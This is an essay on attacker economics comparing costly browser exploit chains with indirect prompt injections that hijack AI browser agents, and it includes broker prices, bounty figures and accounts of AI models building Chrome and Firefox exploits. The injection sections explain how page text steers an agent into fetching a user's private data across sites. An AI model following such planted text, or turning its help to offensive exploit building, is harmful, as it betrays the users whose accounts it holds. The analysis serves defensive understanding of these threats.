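# Attacker economics: hijacking AI agents without a memory corruption bug

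## Why did costly exploits protect browser users?

Attacker economics is the part of computer security that studies attacks as business decisions. It considers what an attack costs to prepare, what it costs to repeat, and how much of the proceeds the attacker can expect to keep. It helps explain why most people browse for years without a stranger taking over their computer through a web page, even though browsers have always contained serious flaws and their makers keep finding new ones.

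Browser users were protected partly because exploits were expensive. Taking over an up-to-date browser has required rare flaws and skilled people to turn them into a working attack, and a single software update could make that attack worthless. AI agents that read web pages and act for their users have given attackers another route, because text on a page can be enough to hijack one. Whether this undoes the older protection, which was narrower than it first appears, depends on what that protection consisted of.

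### From a programming error to a full chain

A memory corruption bug is a programming error that lets an attacker change a program's memory in ways its developers did not intend. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program receives more data than it set aside room for and writes the excess over whatever lies next to that space in memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can get the program to run it as commands. Bruce Schneier's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) traces this and several other kinds of attack to the mixing of data with commands.

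Such bugs are common in browsers because much of the code is in C and C++, which leave memory management largely to the programmer. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, analysed 912 serious security bugs dating from 2015 onwards. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that around 70% were of this kind, and half of those occurred when a program used memory after releasing it.

An exploit is working code that uses one or more bugs to take control of a program or device. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that an input that only crashes a program may give the attacker nothing to build on, and that an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a well-defended one. The highest prices therefore go to dependable exploits rather than to bugs alone.

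The first browsers ran as a single process, meaning one running program with one area of memory. One exploit was enough to compromise it, and Chromium engineers recall that a web page that did so could install malware and reach the files on the disk. Chrome now uses a renderer process to read a page's code and draw the page, and a separate, more privileged browser process to deal with the rest of the computer. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* explains that renderers need no direct access to disk, network or devices, so Chrome can run them in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that withholds that access. An attacker who takes over a renderer therefore controls a program that can do little beyond handling web pages.

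Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one website from reading another website's data. Without it, any page a user opened could read the email open in another tab.

The policy was weak for a long time because pages from several sites shared one renderer, and an attacker who controlled it could read all of those sites' secrets. Before 2015, this took only one bug, according to a Google (2022) post on attacks against Chrome. Google responded with Site Isolation, which gives each site its own renderer and has the browser process check every request a renderer makes. According to Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, even a successful exploit should not give an attacker access to other sites' passwords, page contents, or cookies, the small records that keep a user logged in. However, Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*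 describes full isolation only on desktop computers. On most Android phones, isolation is partial and focuses on sites that people log in to, and Chrome for iPhones has none.

An attacker who wants control of the computer itself therefore needs a full chain of exploits to get from a web page through every browser barrier. One exploit takes over the renderer and another breaks into the browser process or the operating system, and either step may need more than one bug. In Google's words, "a single bug is almost never sufficient to do anything really bad". In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) described a chain against Android devices that combined a bug in Chrome's renderer with one in the software for a particular make of graphics chip and another in that chip's driver. They also found that all the sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 exploited the operating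 system or the hardware, and none exploited a general weakness of the sandbox. An attacker using such a chain has to pay for several exploits and can reach only people who own an affected device.

### What a patch does to an exploit

The most valuable exploits are zero-days: bugs, or exploits for them, that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet patched. Once a fix is out, the exploit works only on people who have not installed it. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, wrote this decay as a formula. If N systems exist, a share θ of them has the bug, and owners install fixes at a rate λ, then the number still open to attack at time t is

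N × θ × e^(−λt).

A cited study found that patching 90% of vulnerable systems can take more than six months. If it takes exactly six months, then under the formula the number of unpatched systems halves about every eight weeks.

Browser makers have worked to get fixes to users faster. Chrome's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix before it reaches users and build an exploit from it. Google reported cutting that delay from 35 days to an average of 18. Faster updating seems to have changed attackers' behaviour in other software too. Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* examines the most severe flaws in the company's products. The first known exploit appeared more than 30 days after the fix for 11 of these flaws in 2010 and for one in 2013. Microsoft credits much of the fall to customers installing updates sooner.

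Software makers saw this in economic terms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft increases hackers' exploit development costs*, Microsoft set out to triple what criminals had to invest. It planned to do this by making usable bugs harder to find, making reliable exploits harder to write, and shortening the time attackers had to recover their investment.

### Why text can hijack a browser agent

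A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user, often inside the user's logged-in accounts. It chooses its actions using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives in a fitting way. The agent's software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the current page into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs an action, such as opening a link. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is finished.

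An indirect prompt injection, or injection for short, is text placed in content that an agent will read, meant to make the agent follow the attacker instead of the user. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream. The developer may mark off the page's text with labels, but the labels are also text in that stream. Current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Injections resemble buffer overflows in that data is treated as commands. But an overflow comes from a particular mistake that a programmer can find and correct, whereas an injection exploits the ordinary way a language model takes its input.

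None of the barriers described above stops a prompt injection. The attacker's text arrives as page content, the renderer works correctly, and the sandbox stays intact. The attacker gains the use of whatever powers the agent holds, and these can reach across websites. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* reports tests of several agentic browsers, which automatically reused the user's cookies when the agent requested a page. The researchers could therefore get an agent reading one site to fetch private data from another, without a memory corruption bug. Site Isolation denies that access to an attacker who has taken over a renderer. Unlike a full exploit chain, however, an injection does not by itself give the attacker control of the computer.

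*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), from Google's browser team, calls injection the primary new threat to all agentic browsers. It notes that injections can appear in user reviews and embedded third-party content as well as on malicious sites, so an attacker may not need a website.

### The profit condition

For an attacker who wants money, both kinds of attack have to pass the same test. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, offered a simple version: the value of an attack is the profit per exploited victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. For a comparison between exploits and injections it helps to split these quantities further. An attack pays when

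N × q × v > F + N × c.

Here N is the number of people attacked and q is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The value v is what the attacker keeps from each success after the losses and fees of cash-out, the step that turns stolen access or data into money. F is the fixed cost, spent once before the first victim. For a browser attack, it is mainly the cost of building or buying the exploit chain. The marginal cost c is the cost of attacking each additional person. Allodi and colleagues include disguising malware to avoid detection and replacing web addresses that defenders have blocked among such running costs.

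Moving the last term to the other side gives N × (q × v − c) > F. The amount in brackets is the expected margin on each person attacked. If it is positive, the attacker can cover any fixed cost by attacking enough people, provided that enough exist and the attacker can reach them. If it is zero or negative, attacking more people will never cover the fixed cost, however small that cost is.

The figures in the following table are invented and serve only to show how the condition behaves.

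| Invented case | F | q | v | c | People needed for a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly exploit, ordinary users | $900,000 | 2% | $50 | $0.10 | more than 1,000,000 |
| Same exploit, half the users have updated | $900,000 | 1% | $50 | $0.10 | more than 2,250,000 |
| Same exploit, nine in ten have updated | $900,000 | 0.2% | $50 | $0.10 | no number is enough |
| Same exploit, one very valuable person | $900,000 | 50% | $4,000,000 | $100,000 | 1 |
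| Cheap attack, ordinary users | $900 | 2% | $50 | $0.10 | more than 1,000 |

In the first row, each person attacked brings in an expected $1 and costs 10 cents, so the attacker earns 90 cents per person and must attack more than a million people to profit after the $900,000 fixed cost. Patching raises that number until the attacker can't reach it. The fourth row describes the spyware trade, where a 50% chance of earning $4 million is worth $2 million and the costs are $1 million. The last row differs from the first only in its fixed cost, which is low enough that the attacker needs only a thousandth as many people.

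The condition also explains why criminals have not turned to obscure, badly defended programs. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users costs less than one for an application with 10 million, but Carlini and colleagues observe that it does not cost a thousand times less. High fixed costs pushed attackers towards the most popular software, which also had the best defences.

Every use of a zero-day gives defenders a chance to catch a copy, and once they do, the vendor soon patches the bug. An attacker who uses an exploit chain on ordinary people therefore risks losing whatever it might still earn from valuable targets. That expected loss is part of c, and for the owner of a good zero-day it can exceed all the other running costs combined.

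### Whom the price kept out

A high F kept most criminals from using fresh browser exploits at all. Those who owned one saved it for valuable targets because they risked losing an expensive asset.

Direct evidence for the first half comes from a criminal market. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months gaining admission to a Russian forum, then compared seven years of its trade with the security firm Symantec's records of attacks. More expensive exploits were less likely to appear in attacks at scale. Most of the exploits were for publicly known bugs and were far cheaper than zero-days, so the pattern held even at the low end of the price range. However, this is a correlation from a single forum, and the 89 exploits in the sample were for Microsoft, Oracle and Adobe products, so it is indirect evidence about a browser like Chrome.

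Attackers often saved exploits for chosen targets, as the order in which they hit victims shows. Of 16 flaws in Microsoft software that attackers exploited between January 2012 and February 2014, nine first appeared in attacks on specific targets, and attempts at mass exploitation followed months after the fixes. Apple describes the same pattern in mercenary spyware, which private firms develop for states. These attacks cost millions of dollars, often have a short shelf life, and reach a very small number of people, many of them journalists, activists, politicians or diplomats. Apple is describing attacks on its devices in general, but a web page is one way to deliver them.

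More recent counts mostly fit this pattern. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, in all kinds of software. Browsers accounted for less than 10%, which they read as a sign that hardening works, though they warn that attackers have also become better at hiding. They linked nine of the 90 to groups that were probably or certainly after money, close to the previous high of ten in 2023. Criminals with enough capital do buy or build zero-days, so the cost of exploits never protected users completely.

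A high development cost also protects users only as long as attackers have to pay it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces an iPhone exploit kit with five full chains, delivered through web pages. In February 2025 a surveillance company's customer was using parts of it against chosen targets. By summer a suspected Russian espionage group had put the same code on compromised Ukrainian websites, and at the end of the year a financially motivated group in China was running it on a large set of fake finance sites to steal from cryptocurrency wallets. How the kit changed hands is unclear, but the last group is very unlikely to have paid the full cost of developing it. The kit did not work against the latest version of iOS, and Apple had fixed one of its main bugs in January 2024, so nearly two years later the thieves were relying on victims who had not updated.

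High exploit prices never did much to protect people with outdated browsers, because old exploits circulate at a fraction of their original price. Mass attackers also prefer old exploits. Allodi and colleagues, who tested their model on two million recorded attack signatures, argue that these attackers keep using what they have until it stops working. They estimate that about 100 of the 50,000 flaws on record are used in real attacks.

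Criminals could also steal passwords without buying an exploit chain. Pesoli and colleagues cite two yearly surveys of break-ins at organisations. In Verizon's for 2025, 22% of breaches began with stolen or misused credentials, 20% with exploited flaws and 16% with phishing, or deceptive messages. Mandiant's investigators put exploited flaws at 33%, stolen credentials at 16% and phishing emails at 14%. The exploited flaws here are in software of every kind, much of it on company servers. These other routes also weaken the case that price protected browser users. A criminal who can get into a bank account with a fake login page has little reason to buy a browser exploit at any price, so some of the restraint that seems to result from a high F may only reflect that easier methods were available.

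People who use browser agents may also have less of the older protection. Trail of Bits found that many of these products run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, which leaves their users open to injections and to exploits that ordinary browser makers have already patched.

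## What do browser exploits and prompt injections sell for?

An attacker who can't build a browser exploit can try to buy one, and the price is then the fixed cost F. Some buyers have advertised what they pay, and leaks and court cases have exposed other prices. In 2024 one firm offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit. Public prices for prompt injections are much harder to find. The nearest figures are the rewards AI companies pay people who report flaws. Google's reward programme for AI flaws offers at most $20,000.

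These figures measure different things, so they don't show that hijacking an agent costs a hundredth as much as breaking into Chrome. An exploit broker buys exploits from researchers and sells them, mostly to governments. Its price list is a set of offers, each giving the most it might pay for an exploit that meets all its conditions. Confirmed sales are deals that appear in court records or leaked contracts, or that the seller has described. A bug bounty is a reward that a software maker pays for a private report of a flaw, so that it can fix the flaw. Production cost is what someone spends to find the bugs and build the exploit, and sellers rarely disclose it.

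### How the advertised price of a browser exploit rose

Much of the price history comes from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 figures from papers, press reports and leaked documents. It is second-hand and has some errors, including a wrong date for a court sentence, so its older figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

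In a 2012 Forbes article, the journalist Andy Greenberg put the going rate for a Chrome or Internet Explorer exploit at $80,000 to $200,000, and for a Firefox or Safari exploit at $60,000 to $150,000. These rates applied only if the seller dealt with a single buyer, the exploit worked on the newest version of the browser, and nobody told the browser's maker about it.

Zerodium, founded in 2015, was the first broker to publish a price list. It offered up to $80,000 for an exploit that took over a browser and escaped its sandbox, and by January 2019 it was offering up to $500,000 for Chrome. Crowdfense, a Dubai-based competitor, advertised up to $1.5 million for Chrome on Windows that year. In 2024 Crowdfense announced a larger, $30 million programme to buy exploits for phones and browsers, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.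 Pesoli and colleagues list its maximum prices as $3 million for Chrome, $3.5 million for Safari and $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone.

| Year | Who set the figure | Product | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Forbes | Chrome or Internet Explorer exploit | $80,000 to $200,000 | Estimated range |
| 2015 | Zerodium | Browser exploit with sandbox escape | up to $80,000 | Broker offer |
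| 2019 | Zerodium | Chrome exploit | up to $500,000 | Broker offer |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | Exploit for Chrome on Windows | up to $1,500,000 | Broker offer |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Chrome exploit | up to $3,000,000 | Broker offer |
| 2026 | Google | Full chain against Chrome | up to $250,000 | Bug bounty |

A 2022 study of exploit brokers by Dellago, Simpson and Woods found, according to the compilation, that the maximum prices in published lists rose by about 44% a year, enough to double them in just under two years. These prices are offers, and actual payments may have grown at a different rate. The growth rate also depends on the starting point. The price of a Chrome exploit rose by about 25% a year from the top of the Forbes range in 2012 to Crowdfense's offer in 2024, but by about 50% a year from Zerodium's first list in 2015 to the same offer.

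Pesoli and colleagues note that people in the trade attribute the increase to better defences, which make exploits more complex and slower to build. If they are right, the price lists are indirect evidence that production costs have risen too. But ForkLog's *The zero-day market* also credits richer buyers entering the market, and competition between buyers can raise prices even if production costs stay the same. Some offers are also partly advertising. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, made headlines in September 2023 by offering up to $20 million for a complete attack on a phone, and its founder cut the figure to $2.5 million in August 2025.

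More recent offers suggest that Crowdfense has paused its price increases. ForkLog found that in 2026 the broker offered up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $5 million for Android exploits, the same maximums as two years earlier. If they had kept rising by 44% a year, the iPhone maximum would have passed $14 million. ForkLog gives no new price for Chrome.

### What buyers have paid

Charlie Miller, a security researcher, published one of the first accounts of an exploit sale in 2007. According to the compilation, one US government agency offered $80,000 for his Linux zero-day on condition that it worked on a particular version of the system, and he and the agency settled on $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000 for the same exploit. With offers that far apart, a seller had little idea of an exploit's market price.

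A larger set of deals became public in 2015, when someone leaked the files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. Between 2013 and 2015 it had bought three exploits from a Russian researcher, Vitaliy Toropov, for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. All three targeted Flash, a plug-in that most browsers then used to play video and animation, and all were sold non-exclusively, so Toropov could sell the same code to others. Exclusive exploits cost more, though less than sellers asked. The price of one for Adobe Reader fell from an initial $100,000 to $80,500, and the price of one for Windows fell from $150,000 to $95,000.

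Hacking Team paid for some of these exploits in instalments. For the first Flash exploit, Toropov received half the money at once and the rest in two monthly payments. Writing from inside the trade, d'Antoine (2026) explains in *Introducing the Half-Day* that customers can't examine an exploit until they have bought it, and that it may lose its value at any time. Instalments protect the buyer because a patch in the first weeks then costs the seller money too.

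The best-documented recent case is that of Peter Williams, the former general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its close allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, which the State Department has identified as Operation Zero, SecurityWeek reports. According to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, his contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and he received $1.3 million.

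Operation Zero offered $20 million for a complete attack on a phone. The $1.3 million for eight items averages $162,500 each, less than a hundredth of that offer, and the compilation treats this gap as the most important finding about exploit prices. The two prices may not be comparable, because prosecutors call the items "components" and the court papers do not identify what they attacked.

The average also understates how close the contracts were to the broker's advertised prices. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) gives their terms from the court record. Williams signed the first, for about $240,000, in 2022. The second known contract, from December 2023, promised $2 million, which, according to the court document, matched an offer the broker had published that September. A third, in June 2025, was for $500,000. If all eight came to $4 million,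 the other five averaged about $250,000, and the $2 million contract made up half the total.

Williams received about a third of what the contracts promised. The broker paid part upfront once it had confirmed that the code worked, and owed the rest only if it kept working. In one case Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The June 2025 contract was for $500,000, with $300,000 due first and the rest in two instalments, the last in September. FBI agents confronted him in August. He may have missed some of the money because the flaws were patched, and some because the scheme ended. At least for the $2 million contract, the broker seems to have agreed to its advertised price but made much of it conditional.

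Williams told the FBI that two of the eight stolen tools were worth about $35 million to his employer, and the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives the same figure for the company's loss. The court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent on top of an earlier $1.3 million, Zero Day reports. Operation Zero could earn more than once from the tools it bought. The Treasury found that the broker had sold them to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Williams had also recognised code held by a South Korean broker as code he had sold.

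Brokers and spyware firms add their own charges before an exploit reaches the agency that uses it. People in the trade have put brokers' commissions at 15% to 17%. Spyware firms sell access to phones and keep the exploits themselves. A price list from the Israeli firm NSO Group, leaked in 2016, included a $500,000 installation fee and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, for a total of $115,000 per phone. Another hundred phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. These prices cover software and service as well as exploits, but they show how a spyware firm spreads a high fixed cost across customers and targets. Even $8,000 per phone is far more than a thief would get from most people's bank details.

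### What software makers pay

Bug bounties for browsers are much lower than brokers' offers. Google revised its Chrome rewards in 2026 and now pays a base reward of $500 for reporting a memory safety problem, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. The reward rises if an attacker could easily reach the bug or do serious damage with it. A full chain can still earn up to $250,000. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* also reports a bonus of up to $250,128 for defeating MiraclePtr, a Chrome protection against attacks that reuse memory a program has already released.

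Google may pay 500 times as much for a full exploit chain as for a basic bug report. Brokers likewise pay for working attacks. Google also no longer pays extra for showing that a bug gives control of the renderer, which is only the first step in a full chain.

Google has cut some rewards to a tenth of what they were. It says AI tools have made long bug reports easy to produce, while its own tools have become better at explaining bugs and suggesting fixes. It now wants short reports with proof that the bug exists. It still expects its total payments for 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. The lower base reward reflects how much a basic report helps Google, so it doesn't show that a complete attack on Chrome has become ten times cheaper to build.

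Crowdfense's $3 million offer is twelve times Google's reward for a full chain, or about six times the reward with the MiraclePtr bonus. Google needs enough evidence to fix the bugs, while a broker's customer needs an exploit that works reliably, escapes notice and stays secret. Sellers to brokers may have to support the exploit for months and wait for part of their money. They also take on legal risks that someone who reports to Google avoids. Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws so that software makers can fix them, pays $500 to $150,000 in its regular programme, ForkLog reports, and up to $1 million for exceptional attacks at its Pwn2Own contests.

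### Why a price is not a production cost

Pesoli and colleagues describe the price of a security product as a function of five things:

P = f(U, S, X, R, A).

U is the product's usefulness to the buyer, S is its scarcity, X is its exclusivity and the conditions under which it must work, R is legal and disclosure risk, and A is the buyer's alternatives. Production cost isn't in the formula, but it affects the price indirectly by making products scarcer when people can't sell them at a profit and stop making them.

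They calculate production cost separately. Their formula is for defenders who use AI to search for bugs, but the same accounting applies to an attacker's search. Suppose a search yields n possible bugs, of which a share s are real, and a share e of the real ones are exploitable. If G is the cost of the search, V the cost of checking the results and I the cost of establishing which bugs an attacker could use, then

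cost per exploitable bug = (G + V + I) / (n × s × e).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team spends $20,000 on a search that yields 1,000 candidate bugs and $80,000 on checking them. If 5% are real, the team has found 50 bugs at a cost of $2,000 each. It then spends another $100,000 to find out which of them are exploitable. If one in ten is, the team has five exploitable bugs at a total cost of $40,000 each. A reliable full exploit chain costs even more.

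A headline figure for the cost of "finding a bug" may refer to any of these stages. It can be far below the cost of a finished exploit, which can in turn sell for far more than it cost to build. Researchers at the security firm XBOW built a three-bug Chrome exploit chain in six days with a publicly available AI model, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). What they spent doesn't necessarily indicate what a broker would pay.

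The Williams case shows the difference between price and development cost most clearly. Williams spent almost nothing on development because his employer had already paid for it, so the $1.3 million he received shows what a buyer was willing to pay but little about what the tools cost to make.

Sales can still set a loose upper limit on production cost, because someone who repeatedly builds and sells exploits for $40,000 presumably expects to cover their costs. For a non-exclusive exploit, the limit is the total income from all buyers, so Toropov might have spent more than $40,000 on a Flash exploit and still made a profit by selling it to several customers.

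### The missing price for injections

Brokers' published offers cover phones, browsers, messaging apps, office programs and servers. The compilation, which runs to 2026, lists roughly 150 prices, none of them for a prompt injection. Offers on criminal forums show a similar pattern. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports a study by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE of exploits offered on underground sites between January and October 2026. Exploits that run an attacker's code on a remote machine made up 34% of the offers, and those that give an attacker more power on an already breached machine made up 27%. Tools for exposing confidential information accounted for 10%. Three other categories accounted for 7% each: bypassing logins or taking over sessions, weakening security software, and phishing.

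These categories add up to 92%, and the others he names are attacks on databases, disruption of services and unauthorised file uploads. A seller could have described an attack on an AI agent as a way to expose data or as phishing, so the breakdown can't rule out a few such sales. But it suggests that injections were not a major product on these forums.

Lack of demand is a poor explanation for the missing market, because criminals want the kind of access an injection can provide. One seller in the BI.ZONE study offered a tool that supposedly took over a Google account after the victim clicked a single link, giving access to the user's session and connected services. Nobody has independently confirmed that it worked. Like a hijacked agent, it would have let the buyer act inside someone's account without taking over the computer.

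SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI bounty programme offers up to $20,000 and that OpenAI has a bounty programme for abuse and safety risks. Google's maximum AI reward is less than a tenth of its top reward for a Chrome exploit chain, but forty times the base reward for a memory safety bug.

### Why there may be little to sell

Four properties of prompt injections could explain the thin market: other people can easily find the same attack, a seller can't guarantee exclusivity, the attack may fail, and it may soon stop working. No sales data exist to test these explanations directly, but the exploit trade offers some evidence because exploits have the same problems to a lesser degree.

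Easy rediscovery lowers an exploit's price but doesn't destroy the market for it. The value of a zero-day depends on the belief that only the seller and the customer know about it, and d'Antoine argues that AI has weakened that belief for popular software. She calls an exploit in such software a "half-day" because the software's maker doesn't yet know about the bug, but AI systems are searching the code so intensively that the exploit must have a shorter life. She thinks half-days are still worth buying, though at greater risk. A prompt injection is probably easier to rediscover than a memory corruption exploit, because an attacker writes it in ordinary language and doesn't need to know the program's code, but it may still be saleable.

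Exploits can sell for substantial sums even when they are not exclusive. Hacking Team bought Flash exploits knowing that the seller could offer them to others. In a 2024 forum advertisement, a seller asked about $30,000 for a non-exclusive exploit against a company's remote-access system and $60,000 for an exclusive one. These were asking prices for a single product, but they are consistent with the Hacking Team deals, in which buyers paid tens of thousands of dollars for tools they might have to share. Weak exclusivity could halve the price of a prompt injection, but the injection could still sell.

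Unreliability would matter more to some buyers than to others. An intelligence agency that has one chance to reach a particular diplomat may find an attack that works one time in five almost useless, especially because each failure leaves text that a defender can find. A thief who places the same text where thousands of agents will read it can accept that success rate. Sellers could also handle the uncertainty as exploit sellers do, with a test before the first payment and instalments afterwards. Unreliability is therefore a better explanation for why brokers who serve governments don't list injections than for why criminal forums don't.

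An attack is worth less to a buyer if it is likely to be blocked soon. Suppose it earns w dollars a month and has a chance h of being blocked at the end of each month. It will last 1/h months on average, so its expected earnings are w/h. For an attack that earns $50,000 a month, that is $1 million if the monthly chance of being blocked is 5%, and $100,000 if the chance is 50%. An agent's developer can often change the model or its filters on the company's own servers, without waiting for users to install anything. If developers act quickly and their changes stop the attack, h is high and a buyer has little time to recover the price. But changing a few words may be enough to revive the attack. A buyer would then be paying for the seller's ability to keep finding new versions, and might prefer a service to a single text.

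The market for injections may also be thin for a simpler reason, which is that buyers can make their own. A buyer won't pay more for an attack than it would cost to produce in-house, allowing for the delay. A full exploit chain is expensive to produce because few people can build one. But if a criminal can write a working injection in an afternoon, they have no reason to buy one, even if it would earn a lot of money. A thin market can therefore mean either that injections are worth little or that they are so cheap to make that nobody needs a seller. The first would be good for users and the second would be bad.

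Government buyers may have another reason not to buy injections. According to ForkLog, they mainly want a guaranteed period of secret access. An exploit chain that installs spyware on a phone can provide this, but an injection usually gives its author the agent's powers only while the agent is working on a task. That alone could keep injections off the brokers' lists, whatever their price.

Low production cost and short life seem to be the explanations that best fit the pattern on criminal forums, where buyers accept shared and imperfect tools. But the evidence is mostly a lack of advertisements, and people who trade successfully in private don't publish their prices. Most of what is known about exploit sales comes from leaks, prosecutions and sellers who chose to talk.

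### What a low bounty can show

A bounty depends on what a report is worth to the company. For an ordinary bug, Google pays for information that lets it fix the problem for every user. A report of a single prompt injection may be worth less because it is another example of a weakness the company already knows about. The reward could then be low even if the researcher spent months on the attack.

Rewards also depend on how many reports a company receives. When AI tools produced a flood of reports, Google cut its payments for basic Chrome bugs and asked for better proof. A company that receives many similar injection reports has the same reason to pay little. It may also refuse to pay for a whole class of attack, perhaps because it wants its own researchers to handle the problem. A report of such an attack then earns nothing, even though the attack cost something to develop.

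If independent researchers regularly claim bounties of $20,000 or less for working hijacks, at least some of them can probably produce one for less than the bounty. This doesn't always hold, because some researchers work for reputation, for a salary or out of curiosity, and a successful report has to make up for all the attempts that earned nothing. A researcher also needs only one demonstration to claim the reward, while a thief needs an attack that works on enough strangers' agents, for long enough, to bring in more than it costs.

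## Has AI made memory corruption exploits cheap as well?

Most of the prices that make browser exploits look expensive date from before AI systems could write such exploits. In August 2026 a researcher working with AI agents built a full exploit chain against Chrome in six days, for about $40,000 in AI charges. That is a small fraction of what a chain used to cost, though it leaves out other substantial costs. The same tools also help browser makers find and fix bugs before attackers exploit them, so an exploit can become cheaper to build but lose its value sooner.

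### A Chrome full chain in six days

XBOW's chain combined three bugs to run code outside Chrome's sandbox on Windows when a user opened a web page, with no further click. Google fixed the bugs and paid its top reward of $250,000. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) estimates that a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build such a chain before language models.

He built it with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and developed the parts of the exploit. People chose the targets, questioned the agents' results, redirected unproductive searches and decided which parts to join. XBOW credits the result to the model and decades of experience in offensive security, in a press release carried in 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026).

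The $40,000 covers neither that expertise nor the preparation. The Hacker News reports that XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January and that its first full chain took two months. By August the company had tools, working habits and a finished example to learn from.

Pesoli and colleagues put an expert's time at $100 to $250 an hour in their estimate of the cost of checking bug reports. At those rates, and 160 hours a month, four people working for six to nine months cost between $384,000 and $1.44 million. One person working twelve hours a day for six days costs $7,200 to $18,000, which brings the total for XBOW's second chain to between $47,000 and $58,000. At the same hourly rate, the reduction in labour makes the new chain roughly 8 to 25 times cheaper than the old one.

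An attacker starting from nothing would also have to pay for something like XBOW's first chain. If four people worked on that chain full time for two months, their labour alone cost $128,000 to $320,000, though XBOW hasn't published the real figure. An attacker pays for this groundwork only once, so the saving grows for a group that keeps building chains.

XBOW also needed less from its exploit than a criminal or a spy would. It demonstrated the chain on Chrome Beta, the browser's test version, and didn't need to hide it or keep it working for months. Even a prize-winning exploit can fail often, as SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* shows with an escape reported in April 2025 that worked 70–80% of the time.

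Other skilled teams have taken longer. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain of five Chrome bugs that its researchers built with several AI tools in three months of part-time work. The chain reached the browser's graphics process but did not give control over the whole computer. Six days may therefore be close to the best a specialist team could do in mid-2026.

Even so, a fall of this size matters for the profit condition. The hypothetical $900,000 exploit in the first section needed more than a million targets to pay off, but at a fixed cost of $60,000, 67,000 would be enough. The owner also has less reason to save the exploit for a diplomat when a replacement costs $60,000.

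### How much expertise is still needed?

If XBOW's researchers supplied much of the value, the fall in price benefits only attackers who employ similar researchers. Results from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggest that newer models need less help from such people.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which they gave a model flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages, and asked it to write working exploits. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it got partway, gaining control of some of the processor's working memory.

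The 181 successful exploits used flaws that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed, and they ran against the JavaScript engine alone, so they did not amount to 181 ways into a user's computer. Pesoli and colleagues note that the earlier attempts also ran with security features removed, and that Firefox's other defences would have stopped both successful exploits. Those attempts cost about $4,000, or $2,000 per success. Anthropic's post gives no cost for the Mythos run, but even if it cost ten times as much, each success cost about $220. Turning a known flaw into a first working exploit has become very cheap, but a full chain needs several more steps.

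Mythos Preview also wrote some memory corruption exploits. One combined four flaws to escape both the renderer and operating system sandboxes of a browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let them run code on another machine, and found a complete exploit in the morning. Carlini and colleagues don't say how often this worked or which software it involved.

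Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. By October 2026 the company had another model, which it used only for internal research. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that this model built over a few months, each using one or more flaws.

| Target | What the attack does | What the attacker needs |
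|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs code on the computer, outside the sandbox | A visit to a web page |
| Safari | Reads data from other sites where the user is logged in | A visit to a web page |
| Android phone | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The phone itself and a cable |
| Windows server | Crashes the server and keeps it down | A server that accepts a newer type of web connection |
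| Linux server | Gives full control of the machine | A server with a particular network feature in use |
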